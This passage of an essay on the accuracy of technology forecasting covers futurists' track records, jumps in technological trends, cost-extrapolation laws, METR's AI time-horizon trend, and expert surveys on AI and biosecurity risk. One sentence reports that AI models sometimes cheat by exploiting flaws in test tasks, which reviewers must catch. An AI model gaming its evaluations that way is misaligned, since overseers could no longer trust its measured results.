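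One of his reasons is that some forecasts are vague. A 1964 forecast put "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but gave no measure of reliability. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but Mullins's team found no source with figures for exactly that year. Old forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores or tell whether a failed forecast was a bold guess or a confident prediction.

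Forecasters can build a good record by predicting only easy things. Asking ordinary educated people the same questions at the same time would expose this, but almost nobody did. Mullins's figure for random guesses was meant to make up for the missing comparison, but Muehlhauser doesn't find it convincing. He also doubts that the forecasters tried very hard to be accurate, since even in the most prominent exercises he found no sign that the people responsible ever went back to check. Nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, so a difference in success between two methods may have some other cause. A modern forecaster who has practised estimating probabilities may also do better than Kahn and Wiener did.

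These objections weaken the overall percentages more than the differences between fields, because each study applied the same rule to every field. Three of the studies found similar differences. Albright found computing and communication easier to foresee. In Kott and Perconti's study, predictions about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues found better results for computers and robots, but said their data did not explain why. The pattern is probably real, but Albright's steady trends are only one possible reason for it. Another is that the predictions about computers may have been easier. In 1967 many large firms already owned computers, so predicting more of them took less imagination than predicting human hibernation.

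Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, took a more favorable view in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He reported on work by Arb Research, a small consultancy that spent about eight weeks finding and scoring old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose these three because they had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, had probably thought about them with some care, and were not famous for having been right. He asked only whether they had done about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person does when trying some random thing, and he thought they had.

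On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky used this result in an argument about AI. He thinks the main predictions about transformative AI are better bets than the three writers' predictions were. Even if they are only as good, he argues, people should give much more attention to the idea that this could be the most important century in history. He considers the other research on futurists broadly consistent with his view, though mostly ambiguous.

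The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group and reached the opposite conclusion, that futurists' record is quite bad overall. Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of forecasters and partly from the scoring, which needs a lot of judgement. Gavin Leech of Arb reports often smirking at a claim from the 1950s while scoring, then realising that it had come true under another name. A more hurried grader would have marked it wrong.

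Karnofsky's conclusion requires weaker evidence than Muehlhauser wanted. A grant-maker choosing between two projects wants to know whether a forecast has a 30% or a 70% chance of being right, but can't learn this from the old records. Evidence that such forecasts are sometimes right is enough to justify investigating one, and all of these studies provide it.

### Technologies that nobody forecast

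All the scores so far measure only whether listed forecasts came true, so a technology that nobody forecast cannot lower them. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, and add that an army can suffer as much from failing to foresee a weapon as from waiting for one that never comes.

Suppose Ada and Ben, the two chemists who disagreed about the battery, each list the important new technologies they expect over the next thirty years. Ada is careful and lists 20, while Ben lists 100. Thirty years later, 60 important new technologies have appeared.

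| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (on the list, and appeared) | 15 | 45 |
| False alarms (on the list, but did not appear) | 5 | 55 |
| Misses (appeared, but not on the list) | 45 | 15 |
| Share of the list that came true | 75% | 45% |
| Share of new technologies foreseen | 25% | 75% |

Ada is a much better forecaster than Ben by the method of Albright or of Kott and Perconti, but someone who relied on her would have had no warning of three-quarters of what happened. Ben warned of three-quarters of it, but he also raised 55 false alarms. Which list is more useful depends on how harmful false alarms and misses are, and the usual score doesn't account for either.

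Counting the technologies that forecasters missed requires a list of everything important that appeared, and there is no agreed list. Two studies have tried to count them anyway. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked at the "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, ten each year. By about 2015, four of the forty had annual sales above 10 billion dollars. Funk then searched the business press and found eight other technologies that had passed the same mark but had never been on the magazine's lists. They included cloud computing, tablet computers and smartphones, which had sales of 400 billion dollars. The magazine's only pick from those years related to smartphones was viruses that infect mobile phones.

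Eight is a minimum, since Funk wasn't trying to find them all. Even with that minimum, the editors identified at most four of twelve. But Funk measured impact in money, so the magazine might do better in a study of capabilities.

*Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) examines better material, because its forecasters had stated probabilities. In 2001, panels of experts estimated how likely various advances against Alzheimer's disease and heart disease were to be in wide use within twenty years. About seventeen years later, new panels, which included some of the original members, judged 15 of 17 forecasts close to correct or at least in the right direction. They counted three missed innovations: brain scans that reveal the proteins involved in Alzheimer's disease, replacement of heart valves through a thin tube, and a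 pacemaker treatment that makes the two sides of the heart beat together.

The figure of 15 makes the forecasters look somewhat better than they were. The 2001 panel gave no advance against Alzheimer's disease more than a 40% chance, and none of the predicted advances arrived, but the judges counted most of those forecasts as close to correct because research was still going on. On heart disease, the panel gave a 100% chance that magnetic resonance scans would replace the usual way of examining the heart's arteries, in which a doctor threads a tube into them. That didn't happen, which is an infinite error by the formula for surprise. But some hospitals had begun using a different kind of scan instead, so the panel was wrong mainly about which scan it would be.

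### Measuring a jump in years

Researchers can also study surprises without any forecasters. They take a record that people have improved over a long time, such as the height of the tallest building, and check how wrong a simple extension of the trend would have been. A single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate is called a *discontinuity*. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for discontinuities in the history of other technologies to learn whether AI was likely to improve in leaps.

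AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measures a jump like this:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since the old record)

Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. Now someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. If the old trend was exponential, the calculation uses a steady yearly percentage instead of a fixed amount.

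*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results for 37 or 38 trends (it gives both numbers). The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, from 63 events. Many of the old trends were too short or uneven for a large departure to mean much, so the researchers also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend. Ten events passed that test and were worth more than a century of progress.

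| Event | Record that jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
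| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of an explosive for its weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

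Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contain at least one jump of this kind. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper limit for similar trends because its researchers were looking for jumps. They collected inventions that sounded sudden, from their own knowledge, from searches and from suggestions for which they offered a reward, and then looked for records connected with those inventions. Estimating the true frequency would require a random sample, and nobody has a list of all technological trends to draw one from.

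Whether progress looks sudden also depends on which measures are chosen. Four of the ten events are about crossing the Atlantic faster, which is a narrow area of technology. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so there was no jump for texts longer than about 1,400 words, which would have arrived sooner by ship. Physicists had worked out beforehand that nuclear weapons were possible, and the weapons were a huge jump in power for their weight but not clearly in power for their cost.

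After settling the record of past progress, a researcher must still decide how the old trend would have continued. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump equal to some 400 years of progress if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate. Grace noticed that the growth rate of British warships had been rising, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the jump equals only 11 or 13 years of progress. No ship could have followed the curve for long, and the *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure.

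Important inventions can arrive without a big jump in the obvious measure. The researchers found no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, or in the strength of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition much more accurate in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

The study establishes that large jumps happen in quite different kinds of technology. After doing it, Grace thought they were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. She also noticed that a jump often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check, but if it holds, a person who has just seen a jump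 should expect fast progress afterwards.

### Whether insiders expected the jumps

A jump in a record would have surprised someone who knew only the record. People close to the work usually knew more.

Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by passenger liner, and liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 16 hours, at about four times the speed of the best liner. This would have astonished anyone following only ships, but the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the flight before the First World War, and several crews were preparing to attempt it when the war ended. Aeroplanes had become faster every year, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. The record then jumped because it reflected years of gradual improvement in speed all at once.

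Grace thinks that the intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out at about 7,000 knots to make even the shortest Atlantic crossing. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin, and someone who compared the progress of rockets with that of aeroplanes could have predicted this. But in December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that such a missile was impossible and would remain so for many years. By February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann was advising the Air Force that it could have one by the early 1960s. The Soviet Union tested one successfully in August 1957. The missile itself can't have surprised von Neumann's committee much, although the date and the country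 may have.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are a better example of a jump that specialists did not expect. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911. A 1957 theory explained the effect, and physicists took it to rule out superconductors above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and in 1987 a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, did so above 90 kelvin.

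AI Impacts measured the ceramic superconductor of 1986 as a jump of 26 years of progress and the one of 1987 as a jump of 140. The 1986 jump probably surprised physicists more, because it came from a kind of material that hardly anyone had thought worth testing. Laboratories then began trying similar ceramics, and it was no longer strange to expect a much higher record within a year or two.

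## Extrapolating measured trends

Jumps like the one in superconductors are uncommon. In most years a technology improves at roughly its usual rate, and a forecaster can assume it will continue to. Forecasters call this *trend extrapolation*, and it did better than average in Mullins's collection of old forecasts. It requires no theory of how the technology works, but it requires past measurements, so it could not have helped Szilard in 1933, when there was no chain reaction to measure.

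### Two laws of falling cost

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a silicon chip was doubling every year. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the doubling time later lengthened to 18 months and then to two years. Lengthening the doubling time from one year to two reduces growth over twenty years from about a millionfold to about a thousandfold.

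Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost changes by the same percentage every year:

cost after *t* years = cost now × e^(*μt*)

Here *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. If *μ* is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves in about seven years.

The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936. He thought that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have already made:

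cost = *B* × (total units made so far)^(−*w*)

*B* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* describes how quickly manufacturers learn. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, whether the doubling takes one year or thirty. A government that wants cheap solar panels can wait for them if Moore's law is right, but if Wright's law is right, costs fall only as more panels are made, so somebody has to buy the expensive ones first.

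In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to the data available by a given past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, followed closely by Moore's law. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast later data so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. The choice of technology affected the size of the forecast errors about ten times as much as the choice of rule.

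Moore's and Wright's laws did about equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. If total production grows at a steady rate *g*, Wright's law becomes

cost = constant × e^(−*wgt*)

which is Moore's law with *μ* = −*wg*. While production keeps growing steadily, nobody can tell from the data whether time or experience is lowering the cost. The two laws also tend to fail together. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), their errors nearly always had the same direction and a similar size.

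### How fast the error grows

A single predicted cost is of little use without a range around it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide that range should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Taking logarithms turns equal percentage changes into equal steps, so a fall from $100 to $50 counts the same as a fall from $10 to $5. Each year the logarithm moves by a steady amount *μ*, the drift, plus a random shock:

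log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + shock

The shocks average zero and have variance *K*², so *K* is the size of a typical shock. Their effects don't fade. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 15% more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes, then continues at that rate for *t* years. She can go wrong in two ways. The future will bring *t* new shocks, and because the variances of independent shocks add up, these contribute *K*² × *t*. Her estimate of the drift is also slightly off, because an average of *m* noisy changes has variance *K*²/*m*. She repeats that mistake every year, so after *t* years it is *t* times as large and its variance is *t*² times as large. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two contributions add:

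variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. The variance of a ten-year forecast is then 0.0225 × (10 + 100/33), or about 0.29. Its square root is 0.54, so the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of e^0.54, or 1.7, in either direction. The table compares this with a forecast based on only five changes.

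| Years ahead | Typical error after 33 past changes | Typical error after 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.16 | factor of 1.18 |
| 10 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.3 |
| 20 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 4.5 |

A short record hardly affects the accuracy of a forecast for next year but makes a forecast for twenty years ahead much less accurate. The table assumes that the forecaster knows *K*. In practice she must estimate it from the same few changes, so her range should be even wider.

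Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years for 53 technologies, each based on only the five preceding yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are linked from year to year, so one unusually good year tends to follow another. A version of the model with linked shocks matched the errors well, but Farmer and Lafond had chosen the strength of the link, 0.63, to produce that match. Their estimate from the cost records was 0.25, which was too weak to match the errors.

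With linked shocks, the forecast for solar panels starts from 82 cents per watt in 2013 and gives a middle estimate of about 15 cents in 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to just over a dollar. It gives a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013, compared with about 1% under the simpler formula.

The test makes trend extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond had data on 66 technologies but left out 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which technologies to leave out. Even for the technologies that improved, forecasts more than about eleven years ahead tended to be too optimistic.

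Costs may also be easier to extrapolate than other quantities. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth in solar energy use and found that solar could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027, though they warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does. In 2026, solar's share is still far below 20%.

Few researchers test their extrapolations. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the full text of 327 articles and kept only 25. The rest did not describe their methods or data clearly, or did not check their forecasts against data they had held back.

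### METR's time horizon

AI has no obvious equivalent of the price per watt. Researchers usually score AI models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, but within a few years the best models complete nearly all of the tasks and their scores can barely rise further. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wanted a scale that covers both very weak and very strong models.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They collected 170 tasks in software and AI research. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and a long one was to make a program for testing share-trading strategies run much faster, which took eight hours. They timed skilled people on most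 of the tasks, had each AI model try each task about eight times, and fitted a curve:

probability of success = *σ*(*β* × (log *h* − log *d*))

Here *d* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability and 0 into one half, so the model has a 50% chance of success when *d* equals *h*.

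GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a time horizon of about 2 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, reached 59 minutes. The time horizons of models released between the two fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, doubling about every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. A later version of the paper gives 207 days.

Anyone could have turned this into a forecast in March 2025. A year contains 365/212 = 1.72 doublings, so the horizon of the best model should have grown from 60 minutes to 60 × 2^1.72 minutes, or about 3.3 hours, by February 2026 (3.4 hours using the 207-day figure). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, as about 12 hours. At the 212-day rate, AI models would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027.

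METR had changed its tests in the meantime, so the comparison is not exact. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and moved to different testing software (METR, 2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon stayed at about an hour, but GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Estimates of long horizons are imprecise in any case. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

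Farmer and Lafond's data give a rough idea of how unusual the error was. In their data, technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, and *K* is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. METR's long trend corresponds to a rate of 1.19, higher than that of any technology they studied, which would make *K* about 0.92. With six years of data, a forecast one year ahead would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.7. The actual error was a factor of 3.6. An error at least that large in the same direction has a probability of about one in ten, or 3.3 bits of surprise. This estimate is rough because it applies a pattern found in costs to a test score, but it suggests that the error was ordinary for something that changes so fast.

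### Choosing the years afterwards

One could argue that progress had sped up in 2024, so a good forecaster would have ignored the older models. Kwa and colleagues had also tried leaving those models out. The table applies their doubling times, and those METR published in January 2026, to the same starting point of one hour in February 2025.

| Models used for the fit | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
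|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, published March 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 hours |
| 2024 only, published March 2025 | 104 days | 11.4 hours |
| 2024 only, later version of the same paper | 143 days | 5.9 hours |
| 2023 to late 2025, published January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 hours |
| 2024 to late 2025, published January 2026 | 89 days | 17.2 hours |

The 104-day trend comes very close to 12 hours, but this does not show that trend extrapolation predicted Claude Opus 4.6, because with enough starting years to choose from, one will match almost any result. Kwa and colleagues had less confidence in the recent trend because it rested on so few models, and their main forecast used the long-term trend. METR fitted the last two rows to models released during most of the year in question, so they are not forecasts.

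A fair test would use the weights a forecaster gave each trend beforehand. Suppose in March 2025 she thought the long trend was three times as likely to continue as the 104-day one. The result would have given her about 2 bits of surprise, and she should now trust the faster trend more.

The forecast date depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact horizon of any one model. Kwa and colleagues calculated when AI models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. If every measured horizon were really half as long, the date would be about seven months later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be almost five years later. Extrapolating their long trend gave an 80% range from late 2028 to early 2031, while using only recent models gave a 50% chance of a date in 2027 or early 2028.

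We cannot determine which forecast is better using METR's current tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of early September, it had not added a newer model.

### An audit of the measurements

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data could not support the analysis he had planned. He instead published *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the data covering 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

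Costa wanted to relate AI models' capabilities to their training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. He found both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven of the 62 systems. Companies that keep their models' weights private often don't disclose compute, and he had no estimate for any such model released in 2026. For models whose weights anyone can download, he had compute estimates but no METR horizons.

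AI forecasters face the same difficulty as forecasters who use Moore's and Wright's laws. Kwa and colleagues note that the compute used to train the leading models has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2. Time horizons have grown over the same period, so a trend in time and a trend in compute both fit their growth. If developers run short of chips or money, the two trends will give different forecasts, and seven systems are far too few to show which one to use.

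Costa also compared METR's old and new tests, using seven models measured on both. A doubling on the old tests corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. By that conversion, Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have been about 8 hours on the old tests, and perhaps as few as 6. Even 6 hours is well above the forecast of 3.3, so the new tests probably explain some but not all of the forecast's error.

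Of the 71 measurements in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR. If METR's tasks suit AI models unusually well, all 52 share the same error. But Costa chose systems partly to suit a planned analysis that used METR's data, so METR's share of measurements across the whole field may be lower. The audit is also a preprint by a single author. Costa wants forecasters to state which version of a test they used, how they linked it to earlier versions and how their method did on past data. He does not conclude that forecasting AI is impossible.

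### What a score does not tell

The practical implications of a 12-hour time horizon are much harder to work out than those of a solar panel price of 15 cents per watt. METR warns that such a horizon does not mean the model can do everything a person can do in 12 hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

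Many uses need more than a 50% chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but only about 15 minutes at 80%. The 80% trend has nearly the same slope, so a forecaster can extend it just as easily, but someone still has to decide what success rate a particular job requires.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. A computer can score all of them, and a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as changing circumstances and limited resources, and the average task had about three of these. They thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, though models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

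METR found that, on five real problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models' results matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. A 12-hour horizon may therefore correspond to work that an experienced employee would finish in an hour or two.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

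A time horizon measures capability, so its trend doesn't predict how models will behave. Extending the trend gives an estimate of when models will be able to complete longer tasks, but not of how often they will cheat by exploiting flaws in those tasks. METR's reviewers have to look through test runs for this kind of cheating and correct the results.

Kwa and colleagues chose the one-month threshold independently of the trend, partly because a new employee typically starts to be useful after about a month, and partly because they thought a system that could complete month-long tasks would likely transform society.

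## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI

Human forecasters can consider things that a fitted line leaves out, such as a new kind of chip or a company's unpublished plans. Mullins's collection of old forecasts was a poor test of expert opinion. Since 2022, however, several groups have asked specialists and experienced forecasters for probabilities and numerical estimates about AI, and enough time has passed to score some of the answers.

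### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. They forecast alone at first, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted these four stages to encourage both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people more accurate.

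By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. The table adds the surprise of each outcome in bits.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Surprise | Experts | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
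| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Average | 9.7% | 3.7 | 24.6% | 2.2 |

All four outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to get all four questions wrong. The participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

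Both superforecasters and experts expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore come partly from specialists' optimism about their own field, and not only from their knowledge of it.

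Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat either predicting no change or extending the current trend, neither of which requires expertise. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions, but it would have failed badly on the AI questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, though not enough to beat extending the trend.

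The correlations between accuracy on these short-run questions and people's estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. People who had forecast the early questions well were about as worried about AI as those who had forecast them badly, so short-run accuracy did not show whose views about the distant future to trust.

The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

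### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a publication about AI, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited 421 participants, mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, analysed their answers. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

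| Question | Latest figure given | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
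| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The match on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was well below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement and somewhat above it among those who answered afterwards. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks a stronger model might have scored higher.

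The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be due more to flaws in the test than to the models. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, contain faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A model that had not seen the answers may therefore have been unable to score 88%.

The 20-point error on Cybench had a different cause. Many respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because skill at breaking into computers would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Others didn't extrapolate the existing trend, noting that the tasks were hard.

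The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion for the three companies' combined revenue was out of date, because OpenAI's figure was from August 2024. Their revenue at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so better data would have removed only a small part of the error.

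Over a third of the respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On four of the five benchmarks, between 77% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is close to 80%. The share was lower on Cybench, at 70%, and on revenue, at 58%.

These forecasters look much better at forecasting AI than the superforecasters of 2022, but their task was easier because they were predicting one year ahead instead of nearly three and had recent scores to work from. As a group, they also expected fast progress, and progress that year was fast. Those who expected machines to surpass all human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later.

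Other forecasters have written full scenarios instead of answering separate questions. *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in April 2025, describes how AI companies might automate their own research within about two years. In early 2026 its authors graded the part about 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. At that rate, two years of the scenario would take about three. The authors graded their own predictions, and the single percentage averages very different measures, but they had published numbers that other people could check. The grade is not evidence about the scenario's later and more dramatic events, which depend on AI speeding up AI research.

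### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Forecasts about AI and biology have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to diagnose problems in experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030.

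By April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 already performed as well as a group of top virologists. Many participants' forecasts were therefore wrong by at least five years. Since so little time had passed, these participants must have misjudged what models could already do, not only how fast they would improve.

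The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached this level on the test. By their own estimates, the experts had therefore underestimated the danger by a factor of five. If AI allowed half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

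Active Site, a non-profit, tested whether AI models help novices do experiments, rather than just answer questions about them. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that biologists commonly use to carry genes. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

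Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of a wet lab trial before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the group with the internet alone and 27% of the group with AI would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four people). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI helped a little, but the 27% forecast implied about 21 successes in the AI group.

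The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters came closest with 8% and 16%. The virologists may have underestimated how hard the work is for a novice because they know it well, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, nine raised it, and the rest left it unchanged.

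### A panel that answers every month

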